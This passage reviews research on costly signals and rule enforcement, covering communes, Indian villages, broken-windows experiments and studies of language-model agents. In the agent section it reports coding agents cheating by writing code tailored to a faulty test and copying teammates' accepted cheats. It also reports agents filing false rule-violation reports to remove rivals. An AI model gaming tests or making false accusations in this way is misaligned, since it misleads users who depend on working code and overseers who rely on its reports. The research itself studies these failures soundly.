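The contrast between religious and secular communes is harder to explain if requirements work by giving members more chances to watch one another enforce rules or to practice enforcing them. A secular ban on coffee provides as many of these chances as a religious ban does. Requirements should therefore have helped secular communes too, unless those communes enforced their rules less often. The records don't show who corrected whom, so we can't tell whether they did.

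We can't tell from the data on religious communes whether strict rules screened out half-hearted people before they joined, as in Iannaccone's theory, or let existing members signal their commitment. Lists of who joined and left would help. If shirkers left within a year of a commune introducing a new burden, that would point to screening. If the same people stayed and worked harder, something other than screening must have changed their behavior.

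Henrich (2009), in *Evolution of costly displays*, proposes that this something is belief. People can easily profess beliefs they don't hold, so learners pay attention to whether others act in ways that would make no sense unless they believed what they said. Someone who fasts for a god gives onlookers a reason to take the god seriously. Costly displays then spread and deepen a belief, and people who share it cooperate more. In a signalling model, the display changes what observers think of the performer, whereas in Henrich's account it changes what they think about the god, so cooperation could rise even if everyone already knew how committed everyone else was. This account fits the difference between religious and secular communes well, since a secular commune may have had less of a shared creed for its sacrifices to make credible.

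Communes could also have more rules because they lasted longer. A commune that adds one rule every five years will have ten after half a century, while one that fails after five years will have one. The longer-lived commune would have more rules even if the rules did nothing to help it last, and it would probably leave better records too. To exclude this explanation, researchers would need to count the rules each commune had at a fixed age, say in its second year, and see which communes survived after that.

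Bader, Mencken and Parker used a later starting point of this kind in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, a study of 454 modern American communes. They objected that earlier findings about religion came mostly from comparing religious and secular communes without controlling for other differences. When they added such controls, religion had no significant direct effect on whether a commune that existed in 1995 survived the following years. A commune's population, age and ownership of its land did matter.

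Their result does not contradict Sosis and Bressler's, because it concerns the effect of religion, not of the number of requirements. The word "direct" also matters, because if religion helps communes to recruit members and to last, then comparing only communes of the same size and age removes part of its effect. And any commune already decades old in 1995 had outlived most communes of its generation, so the weak secular ones were missing from the comparison.

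### Religious acts and reputation in two villages

A study of whole groups can't show whether any member learned anything from another's sacrifice. To find out, Eleanor Power spent 20 months in two South Indian villages where Hindus and Christians worship in different ways. Most earlier researchers had asked whether religious people behave better. A signalling theory also requires their neighbours to think they do, and Power (2017) examined this in *Discerning devotion*.

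Regular worship had the strongest connection with villagers' reputations, according to *Religious actions convey pro-social intent* (2016), a news release about the study. The connection was weaker for more spectacular acts, such as having oneself pierced with hooks and swung from a crane. Power was surprised that religious acts mattered so much among people who knew one another well and had plenty of other evidence to go on.

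This isn't necessarily evidence against costly signalling, because regular worship isn't necessarily less demanding than the crane. Half an hour a day adds up to more than 180 hours a year, and someone who does it for show has to keep it up. Neighbours also see the worship hundreds of times, but see the crane only once. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of how demanding a signal is from the effect of how often people see it. Separating them would require comparing people who spend the same total effort on a few large acts with people who spend it on many small ones.

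The neighbours' opinion seems to have had some basis. In *Social support networks and religiosity in rural South India* (2017), Power found that villagers who worshipped regularly, or who performed greater and costlier public acts, were more likely to support others and had more relationships in which support went both ways. The theory predicts this, but well-connected people may also have more reasons to go to the temple.

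A little algebra shows why a correlation can't settle the direction. Let w be how much a person worships and r their reputation, and suppose each affects the other:

r = aw + u and w = br + v,

where u and v stand for unrelated influences on each. A survey provides three numbers, the variance of w, the variance of r and their covariance. There are four unknowns, a, b and the variances of u and v, so many different combinations fit the same data. A large a with b equal to zero would mean that worship earns reputation. A large b with a equal to zero would mean that respected people worship more. More villagers would make the three numbers more precise without adding a fourth.

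Researchers usually deal with this by finding something that changes one variable but not the other. Such natural experiments are unusually hard to find for signals, because an act is informative about character only when the person could have chosen otherwise. Suppose a temple closes for repairs and people nearby worship less. Their neighbours would know why and have no reason to think less of them, so their reputations might not fall even if worship normally affects reputation.

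The same act can also earn different people different reputations. *When does reputation lie?* (Dumas, Barker and Power, 2021) starts from the observation that prominent villagers seem to gain more from religious acts than marginalised villagers do. Its models allow for two causes. Observers may already think better of prominent people, or prominence may change what the signaller gains and loses.

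The first cause alone can have a large effect. Suppose observers trust anyone they think is at least 60 per cent likely to be generous, and that generous people are twice as likely as others to worship regularly. If observers initially think a prominent man is 50 per cent likely to be generous, his regular worship raises their estimate to 67 per cent and they trust him. If their initial estimate for a marginalised woman is 30 per cent, her worship is equally good evidence of generosity, but it raises their estimate only to 46 per cent and they still don't trust her. If she foresees this and stops worshipping, observers lose the chance to correct their low opinion of her.

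Power did not measure whether devout villagers would act against a thief.

### When other people's violations are visible

The political scientist James Q. Wilson and the criminologist George Kelling argued in 1982 that an unrepaired broken window is a sign that nobody cares, which encourages people to break more windows and eventually to commit serious crimes. This "broken windows" theory resembles the silly-rules argument because in both, people use trivial violations to judge how a community would respond to serious ones. But in the broken windows theory, potential offenders make this judgment, rather than members deciding whether to stay.

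Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, tested part of this idea in six experiments in the Netherlands. In each, they made a rule in a public place appear either respected or broken, then watched whether passers-by broke a different rule. To tempt people to litter, for instance, they attached useless flyers to parked bicycles where there was no bin. In the last two experiments, an envelope with a visible €5 note stuck out of a postbox.

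| Rule that others seemed to have broken | What passers-by might do | When the rule seemed respected | When it seemed broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graffiti in an alley | Drop a flyer | 33% of 77 | 69% of 77 |
| No bicycles locked to a fence | Go through a forbidden gap | 27% of 44 | 82% of 49 |
| Return shopping trolleys | Drop a flyer | 30% of 60 | 58% of 60 |
| No fireworks before New Year's Eve | Drop a flyer | 52% of 50 | 80% of 46 |
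| No graffiti on a postbox | Steal the envelope | 13% of 71 | 27% of 60 |
| No litter around a postbox | Steal the envelope | 13% of the same 71 | 25% of 72 |

The fence experiment comes closest to testing a silly rule. Four bicycles stood beside the fence in both conditions, either locked to it or a metre away from it, and locking them to it seems to have harmed no one. Yet the difference between conditions was the largest of the six experiments. Imitation can't fully explain it, because walking through a gap is a different act from locking a bicycle. But the two prohibitions were on signs 60 centimetres apart and both came from the police, so people may have concluded only that nobody took the signs on that fence seriously.

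Keizer and colleagues attribute their results to what they call the cross-norm inhibition effect. People have several goals at once, including acting appropriately, feeling comfortable and gaining money. Seeing that others have ignored a rule weakens the first goal, so the other two have more influence. This explanation doesn't require people to estimate the chance of punishment. Keizer and colleagues argue that such estimates can't explain the results, because police in Groningen generally tolerate littering but not theft, so litter is little evidence of how the police would treat a thief.

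That argument works better against fear of the police than against fear of bystanders. A littered pavement still suggests that neighbours don't object, or don't care enough to clean up. Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, prefer this explanation. They think people considering a minor offence don't research the risk of a rebuke, so they rely on what they can see. If disorder makes sanctions look unlikely, one broken rule encourages people to break another. This is the explanation that matters for silly rules, because it involves learning about enforcement.

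### How well the results hold up

Wicherts and Bakker (2014), in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, doubt the Groningen results. They list confounding factors, observer bias and the lack of a scoring protocol, and point out that Keizer and colleagues never established whether two observers would record the same behaviour in the same way. An observer who knows the walls are covered in graffiti may unintentionally count an ambiguous case as littering.

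They also argue that the statistics make false positives too likely. People who pass at the same time can influence one another, so 77 passers-by may not provide 77 independent observations. Sequential testing, in which researchers check the results as they arrive and decide whether to continue, also raises the risk. When there is no real effect, a researcher who checks five times at regular intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will still find one about 14 per cent of the time.

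The theft experiments provide the weakest evidence. Both use the same 71 people for comparison, nine of whom took the envelope, so an unusually honest group would have exaggerated both effects. Keizer and colleagues report p-values of 0.035 and 0.047, but these correspond to one-sided tests. Their chi-squared statistics give two-sided values of about 0.04 and 0.06. The differences in the fence and alley experiments are much too large to be due to chance alone, though observer bias or an unnoticed difference between sessions could have contributed.

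Keuschnigg and Wolbring repeated two of the experiments in Munich. In the bicycle parking areas of two student dormitories, 35 per cent of students dropped flyers on the ground when the area was clean, and 54 per cent did when it was full of rubbish. The clean condition always came first, and the flyers reappeared a week later, so some students may have lost patience with them. Imitation could also explain the result, since the rubbish and the dropped flyers broke the same rule.

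Their letter experiment tested whether disorder affects a different rule, and they alternated the conditions. They dropped an addressed envelope containing money in front of a postbox and, in the disorder condition, attached two wrecked bicycles to a nearby railing. The share of people who posted the letter fell from 19 to 12 per cent, and the share who stole it rose from 13 to 20 per cent. The effect on theft depended on how much money was visible. With 90 people in each cell, the published totals and tests imply these rates:

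| Money visible | Stolen in clean surroundings | Stolen near wrecked bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | 10% | 21% |
| €10 | 16% | 26% |
| €100 | 14% | 14% |

Keuschnigg and Wolbring conclude that people rely on their surroundings only when little is at stake, and that they think harder about possible gains and losses when they see €100. If so, offenders learn least from trivial violations where protection matters most. The pattern is only suggestive, because although the effect is about 11 percentage points larger at €5 and €10 combined than at €100, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in nine.

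The researchers also expected disorder to be more informative in close-knit places, where it is more surprising. Littering rose by 24 percentage points in the more cohesive dormitory and by 16 in the other. They considered only the first increase significant, but the two increases differ by less than one standard error, so the experiment provides almost no evidence that the dormitories reacted differently. Residents of the cohesive dormitory chose new residents themselves, while a central office assigned most students to the other. The cohesive dormitory's lower littering rate in clean surroundings, 24 per cent compared with 46, could therefore reflect whom the residents let in as much as how they treated one another afterwards.

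In *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, Lanfear (2017) ran a much larger version of the letter experiment in Seattle. He and his co-workers dropped stamped envelopes with a visible $5 bill near postboxes in 13 census tracts and recorded 2,786 passers-by. In the disorder condition, they added litter and a sign covered in graffiti.

| | Passers-by | Posted the letter | Stole it | Walked past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
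| Clean | 1,537 | 10.0% | 1.6% | 88.4% |
| Disorder | 1,249 | 6.2% | 1.8% | 92.1% |

Theft hardly changed, but people were much less likely to post the letter. Only 47 people stole one, so the estimate is imprecise. Theft is unlikely to have doubled, as it did in Groningen, but it could have risen by half. Lanfear also mentions that litter gives people more to look at, so fewer may have noticed the envelope. That would explain why fewer posted it, but it should also have reduced theft, which did not fall. Disorder might therefore have made those who noticed the envelope more willing to steal it. Among people who picked it up, 14 per cent kept it in clean surroundings and 22 per cent in disorder, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

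The largest replication here had similar results. In *Revisiting Broken Windows*, Volker (2017) collected data on 12,528 people in 84 field experiments across 33 neighbourhoods. She found smaller absolute effects than Keizer and colleagues, and the effects varied with the neighbourhood and the individual. These experiments suggest that visible violations make some people a little less careful about other minor rules, and that any effect on theft is small or limited to certain places.

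### Disorder and crime across neighbourhoods

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show what happens when disorder persists for years. Residents may become afraid, go out less and stop intervening, which would let crime and disorder grow further. Lanfear points out that this circular version of the theory can't be estimated from ordinary observational data, because there are more unknown effects than facts to determine them. The same problem arises with worship and reputation.

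Sampson and Raudenbush (1999), in *Systematic Social Observation*, looked for a common cause of disorder and crime. They filmed more than 23,000 street segments in Chicago, rated the disorder in 196 neighbourhoods, and combined this with police records and a survey of more than 3,500 residents. The survey measured collective efficacy, meaning cohesion among residents together with a shared expectation that people will keep order in public. Neighbourhoods with more collective efficacy had less disorder and less violent crime. After the researchers controlled for collective efficacy and other neighbourhood characteristics, disorder no longer predicted crime, except perhaps robbery.

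This weakens Wilson and Kelling's argument, because removing litter would do little about crime if both come from weak informal control. But litter can still inform someone choosing where to live. If residents who tolerate litter also tend to ignore burglars, litter is evidence of burglary even if it doesn't cause it. However, a newcomer who could observe collective efficacy directly would learn little more about crime from the litter.

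Critics objected that Sampson and Raudenbush did not estimate the effect of disorder on collective efficacy. If disorder frightens residents into staying indoors, holding collective efficacy constant hides one of the ways disorder could cause crime. Later reviewers have still found little support for the theory as an account of how surroundings change people. Daniel O'Brien and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that disorder doesn't make residents break the law or think worse of their neighbourhoods (Northeastern University, 2019). Most of that research concerns people who live with disorder, not passers-by who see it briefly, so it doesn't directly overturn the Groningen experiments.

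### Why unpunished violations are poor evidence about enforcers

In the 2018 model, members can tell whether a bystander is a punisher even when nobody breaks a rule. But passers-by in Groningen and Munich mostly saw the traces of violations that nobody had prevented or put right, because successful deterrence leaves no visible trace.

To estimate the share of punishers from the litter on a street, a newcomer would also have to know how many people were tempted to litter and how often someone sweeps. Twelve pieces of litter could mean that 30 people were tempted and bystanders deterred 60 per cent of them, or that 20 were tempted and bystanders deterred 40 per cent. The first street has more punishers, but both look the same. A clean street could have vigilant residents or a good cleaning service.

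Silly rules that people break face to face provide better evidence, because the newcomer can see both the breach and the response. A field experiment could use this to separate the two explanations of the Groningen results. Actors would drop litter in front of passers-by, and in half the trials a second actor would object. The litter would stay on the ground either way, so all the passers-by would see the same violation, but only some would see a bystander enforce the rule. The researchers would then record who stole the letter from the postbox. In some trials, a second objector would rebuke someone for a harmless breach, such as locking a bicycle to the wrong fence. This would show whether enforcing a pointless rule deters thieves as much as enforcing a useful one.

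## Experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents often work in groups where they read one another's messages and files, so, like human newcomers, they have to work out what a rebuke was for. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether such agents can discover a group's rules by watching, and how they react when others enforce a rule or let a violation pass.

### Learning a hidden rule from sanctions

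In *NormGym* (November 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues give a language-model agent 200 steps to learn one of 50 arbitrary norms. The agents in the berry simulations needed far more steps to learn one or two taboos. Li, Zhang and colleagues want to measure normative competence, which they take to include how an agent sanctions others as well as how it behaves.

The agent enters a small grid world, such as a café or a clothes shop, with five to nine scripted agents. It has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The norm might forbid walking on part of the floor, set the direction for walking round the room, require a zigzag queue or reserve a door for agents with a certain shirt colour. Agents are physically able to break the norm, but a red X visible to everyone immediately marks any that do. At least one scripted agent breaks the norm in each run, so the newcomer always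 has a violation to learn from.

After every step, the newcomer writes down its best guess at the norm. It then runs new errands using its final guess, with no further chance to learn. The shortest route always breaks the norm, and a run counts as a success only if the agent finishes the errand without ever breaking it.

| Newcomer | Success in the same room | Success in a new room |
|---|---|---|
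| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88% | 88% |

Opus 5, the strongest model, reached 95.7 per cent of its goals, so the errands themselves gave it little trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm, not obeying it. The human figure of 88 per cent in the table counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, or about four attempts per norm. A person can evidently learn most of these norms, but a typical person may do much worse than 88 per cent.

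The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the agents kept breaking norms and receiving red marks. Guesses improved most after an agent's own violation, less after another agent's, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this guess after watching others make 173 such moves without a sanction, but revised it as soon as it received a red mark itself. Most people reported relying on what happened to others, either alone or together with their own mistakes.

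An agent that learns mainly from its own mistakes would gain little from the extra observations that silly rules provide. If eight agents break a norm equally often, each agent's own violations are only one-eighth of the total. Such an agent also has to offend people to learn, and a real group might expel it before it has learned.

*NormGym* does not test the kind of learning in the 2018 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which group members know the rules but must learn how many others enforce them. In *NormGym*, a red X follows every violation, so the newcomer does not have to learn how reliable enforcement is. The newcomer also cannot sanction anyone, so the test leaves out that part of normative competence.

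Training helped a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most effective exercise combined choosing permitted moves with judging other agents' moves and raised success from zero to 13.7 per cent. Even after this training, the model hardly ever revised its guess after watching others.

### Copying quirks along with the rule

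In *Reading the Room* (October 2026), Wynn and colleagues had a newcomer and two established agents debate answers to difficult exam questions. The newcomer did better when it could read the others' reasoning, but they shared it only if the newcomer's own message followed a silly, hidden rule. Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 rules included adding a musical note, starting with the invented word "gramblix" and writing "drendal" in place of "and". Such a rule resembles an entry screen, but adding a musical note is no burden to an agent that knows the rule, so the rule selects for the ability to learn rather than for commitment.

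The newcomer ran on Gemma-3 4B and the established agents on GPT-5-nano. When the newcomer had only a memory of the last ten debates to work from, it rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. Using Claude Sonnet did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before sending it. They tried four designs:

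- One edits the draft to resemble the established agents' messages.
- One first puts the rule into words and then applies it.
- One compares messages that followed the rule with messages that the group refused.
- One reasons about what each established agent believes and expects.

The model inside the module made a large difference. On average, 69 per cent of messages followed the rule with Gemma 4 31B, 36 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. The most reliable design imitated the established agents without stating a rule. Some of its successes look like luck with particular words. With Qwen3 8B, it began 62 per cent of messages with "gramblix" when the rule required that word, but less than 2 per cent with "zorbax" under an otherwise identical rule.

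The next experiment gave the established agents harmless quirks that nobody enforced. For example, the rule might require a smiley face while one agent wrote entirely in lower case. The better a module followed the real rule, the more quirks it copied. One module concluded that every message needed a certain symbol, a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", although the group enforced only the symbol. Module designs that took refusals into account copied fewer quirks, but still copied some.

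Wynn and colleagues then made copying costly. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. The newcomer and its module knew about the limit, so an agent that could tell rules from habits would have left out the sonnet. But accuracy and obedience to the real rule both fell steeply in nearly every combination of design and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, both fell by more than half. The word limit itself may explain some of the drop, because it leaves less room for reasoning. Still, children do better in a comparable situation. Wynn and colleagues cite experiments by Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a cost.

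GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a similar distraction in *NormGym*. Li and colleagues took eight norms that the model had learned perfectly and made all the scripted agents share an irrelevant habit. The model still scored perfectly on six of them and never mistook the habit for the norm. The difference could be due to the model, which is stronger than those in the debate modules, or to the clearer sanction. A red X shows who did something wrong and when, whereas "No response." could refer to anything in a message. The eight norms were also the ones the model found easiest.

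An agent that mistakes habits for rules wastes effort and, like the newcomers in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, will believe in rules that don't exist. If it enforces them, it will give bystanders false evidence about what the group forbids. Its costly acts are also hard to interpret, because the separating condition assumes that an uncommitted agent drops an act when it would lose more than it gains. An agent that copies a sonnet at the expense of its own answer isn't weighing losses against gains, so the copying shows a tendency to imitate but isn't evidence of loyalty.

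### Whether agents trust those who punish

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeated Jordan and colleagues' trust experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. The Signaller could pay $2 to take $6 from a Helper who had kept all of $10, and the Chooser then decided how much money to entrust to the Signaller.

At first every Signaller punished, so punishment could not distinguish one from another. Cross and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own background and personality. Only some Signallers then punished, and those who did later returned 59 per cent of the money they received in the trust game, compared with 49 per cent for the rest. Punishment now predicted how much a Signaller would return, but Choosers sent 48 per cent of their money whether or not the Signaller had punished.

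The GPT-4o choosers began to use the information only when the prompt made them consider what kind of person their partner was and how they might respond. Choosers then sent 50 per cent to punishers and 41 per cent to non-punishers, a gap of 9 percentage points, compared with 16 among people. The original experiment appeared in *Nature* in 2016, so GPT-4o may have encountered it in training, but if it did, this did not affect its choices without the extra prompt.

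The link between punishing and honesty is partly built into this design. Before acting, each agent describes its approach to fairness and to maximising its own payoff, and that description becomes part of the prompt for its later decisions. An agent that has just called itself fair-minded is likely both to punish selfishness and to return money. Observers of real software agents could similarly use punishment as a clue to the owner's instructions, but only until the owner changed them.

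Cross and colleagues also told some Signallers that nobody would learn of their decision. The share who punished fell from 65 to 49 per cent, so about three-quarters as many still punished when doing so could not earn anyone's trust. The researchers interpret this as a prediction about people, which nobody has yet tested with human participants.

Another problem is that the $2 exists only in the prompt. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that language models put emotion before cost when they punish unfairness. In its game, a player sees someone divide 30 points and can reduce that person's earnings to zero, at a price of up to nine of the player's own ten points. If the price has little influence on whether a model punishes, paying a high price is weak evidence of what the model will do later. For the payment to be good evidence, the cost has to matter to whoever decides, as with burning computing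 power.

Agents can also respond to a signal that contains no information. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of nine models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100. Cooperating with a similar partner can make sense, because if two agents reason alike, one's choice to cooperate is evidence that the other will too. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the score even when told that it came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly discounted such random scores, though they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100.

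Members of a mixed group may interpret the same message differently. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, found that some models treat a partner's public announcement as binding while others treat it as non-binding. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Models would presumably differ in the same way over a promise to punish.

### What an accepted violation teaches

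The experiments in Groningen could not separate the effect of seeing a violation from the effect of seeing that nobody had dealt with it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested these effects separately by showing programming agents the same violation with different responses to it. The study, published in November 2026, consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

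Each agent had to write code that would face a set of tests, one of which was wrong. Correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade code tailored to particular tests and told agents to report any task that they could not complete. An agent could therefore be honest and fail, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. Before submitting, it could open a record of its teammates' code. These are the main results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments:

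| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| Only a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised its author | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

One accepted cheat also raised cheating in other models, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view.

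Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Even after reading that a teammate had lost the credit and been penalised, two-thirds of agents cheated too. The AI reviewer let through only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat themselves. It is unclear how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway, because this experiment had no comparison group with an empty record. The first two rows of the table show that one sentence in the instructions can raise the cheating rate with an empty record from 6 to 44 per cent.

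Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copied a teammate's cheat. Agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the reasons they wrote down and the strong effect of labelling a cheat as accepted or rejected. The cheat may also have shown them a method, since every correct solution failed and the teammate's code passed. Permission cannot easily explain why agents copied cheats labelled as rejected, but the second explanation can, because the method works whatever the label.

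Breaking most silly rules takes no special knowledge. Everyone already knows how to go bareheaded, so someone who sees a bare head learns only whether others object. Rejection might therefore protect a dress code better than it protected the tests in these experiments, although nobody has tried this with language-model agents. Unlike a silly rule, the rule against cheating also matters in most real work, because users depend on code that does what it should.

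The habit of cheating carried over to new problems to a limited extent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. The record for the second problem was empty for both groups, but each agent was still in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. All the problems had the same rule, so the results don't show whether tolerating one kind of violation encourages another kind, as the broken windows theory predicts.

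Objections from teammates worked well if they came early. A chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 64 to 21 per cent when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted. Once the record labelled it as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These warnings combined disapproval with an explanation, much like the messages that made fines more effective in Andrighetto and colleagues' experiment with people. A similar note had almost no effect when it appeared in the record, above an honest agent's code, rather than in the chat.

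Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds when the honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

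### When enforcers have something to gain

An agent gains little by lying when it warns its teammates about a faulty test, but in a competition, a false accusation can remove a rival. In July 2026, Ye and Steinhardt simulated three competitive settings for *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*: marketing on social media, rival chatbot services and fishing in a shared lake. Half of the agents were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents had instructions to win by any means. Others ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings.

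Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and at first every report removed its target. The bad agents used this against their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the specially trained ones filed many false reports, though nobody had taught them to abuse the reporting system, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

The same agents reported mostly real violations in the fishing setting. Overfishing harms everyone who uses the lake, so even a selfish agent benefits from removing agents that overfish. Whether a report is honest evidently depends on what the reporter gains as well as on its character. A report that requires no sacrifice and eliminates a rival is close to the opposite of a costly signal, because it attracts the agents that care least about the rule.

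Ye and Steinhardt tried several remedies. In one, a small language model checked each report before it was acted on. This helped in all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, but an agent could keep filing false reports without penalty. Removing any agent whose report failed the check deterred false reports, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

Their next method keeps a reliability score for each agent. After v valid and f false reports, the score is

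(2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

which starts at 2/3. Every report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused, and the system checks the accused only when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while discredited agents need others to support them. The weakness is that an agent can earn back its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. The final version makes each false report count more than the one before:

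(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

With k set to 3, the two formulas give these scores:

| Reports so far | Simple score | Score with escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 valid, 1 false | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 100 valid, 5 false | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 950 valid, 50 false | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Under the escalating version, it takes ten agents with a half-false record to trigger a single check. To compare the methods, Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each one removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A result of 1 means that it did no better than removing agents at random. With the specially trained bad agents, the results were:

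| Method | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove those who report falsely | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, but no method was best in all 12. Removing false reporters worked best against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, and these agents exposed themselves quickly.

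The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too short to reveal a drawback of escalating penalties. The last two rows of the table of scores show that an agent that is wrong about 5 per cent of the time is slightly more credible than a newcomer after about a hundred reports, but after a thousand hardly anyone listens to it. A group that used this formula for years would eventually ignore its most active enforcers unless it also stopped counting old mistakes.

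Silly rules could make it easier to keep such scores, because anyone can check whether a message contains a musical note. But they would also let a dishonest agent build up credit with little effort. After 100 accurate reports about trivial matters, it could file five false reports against its rivals and still have a score of 0.69, higher than it started with. Without those 100 reports, a single false one would lower its score to 0.33. Keeping separate scores for silly and important rules would prevent this, but it would also give up the benefit of the silly rules, as separate counts of punishers would.

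An observer who assumes that sanctions punish free-riders can be wrong, even when no agent is trying to mislead anyone. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a public-goods game in which players could pay to sanction one another. This option raised final contributions by about 12 tokens among people. It lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among language-model agents, because the agents tended to sanction those who had contributed most. Where this tendency was strongest, it was present in the first round, when there were no earlier sanctions to retaliate against.

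### Populations of agents, and what happened on Moltbook

No published study seems to have added silly rules to a population of language-model agents and measured whether cooperation improved. The closest work deals with useful rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents share a natural resource, can punish one another and vote on a community norm. Because the norm governs how they use the resource, following it directly benefits the other agents.

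*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews other population experiments. In some, agents settle on shared names for things without central coordination. In others, they come to punish those who fail to punish defectors, which is one answer to second-order free-riding. The review criticises these experiments because the experimenter always supplies both the structure of the world and the agents' goal. The behaviour of agents told to maximise their points gives little indication of which rules agents would enforce if left to themselves.

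Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, comes closer to that situation. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents there from late January to the end of February 2026. On 9 February, 96 per cent of all posts were short pieces of code for a token-trading scheme called "mbc-20". Agents in communities unrelated to trading wrote 886 distinct posts about the scheme, of which 305 were complaints. In one, an agent objected that every other post was "mint spam".

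Some of this disapproval came from third parties. Agents complained in 30 of the 60 communities that discussed the scheme but where its posts had never appeared. But complaining on Moltbook takes no effort and carries little risk, and it was rare compared with the violations. Feng and colleagues counted about one complaint for every 2,000 of the scheme's nearly 600,000 posts.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions drew more warnings in their replies than other posts did. They identified both instructions and warnings by keywords such as "run" and "risky", so some replies counted as warnings may only have repeated the subject of the post. They also could not tell whether a warning stopped anyone from following the instructions.

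*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook with five similar Reddit communities, using Reddit comments from before language models were common. When someone challenged a comment, its author returned to the discussion 41 per cent of the time on Reddit and 1.2 per cent of the time on Moltbook. A bystander on Moltbook could therefore see who objected, but almost never whether objecting changed anyone's behaviour.

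The few authors who returned often corrected their mistakes properly, so the agents were capable of correcting themselves. In a controlled test by Zhang and colleagues, telling an agent that it had a reply was not enough to prompt a correction; it had to see the criticism itself. They therefore attribute the silence mainly to how the platform passes messages to its agents, not to the models.
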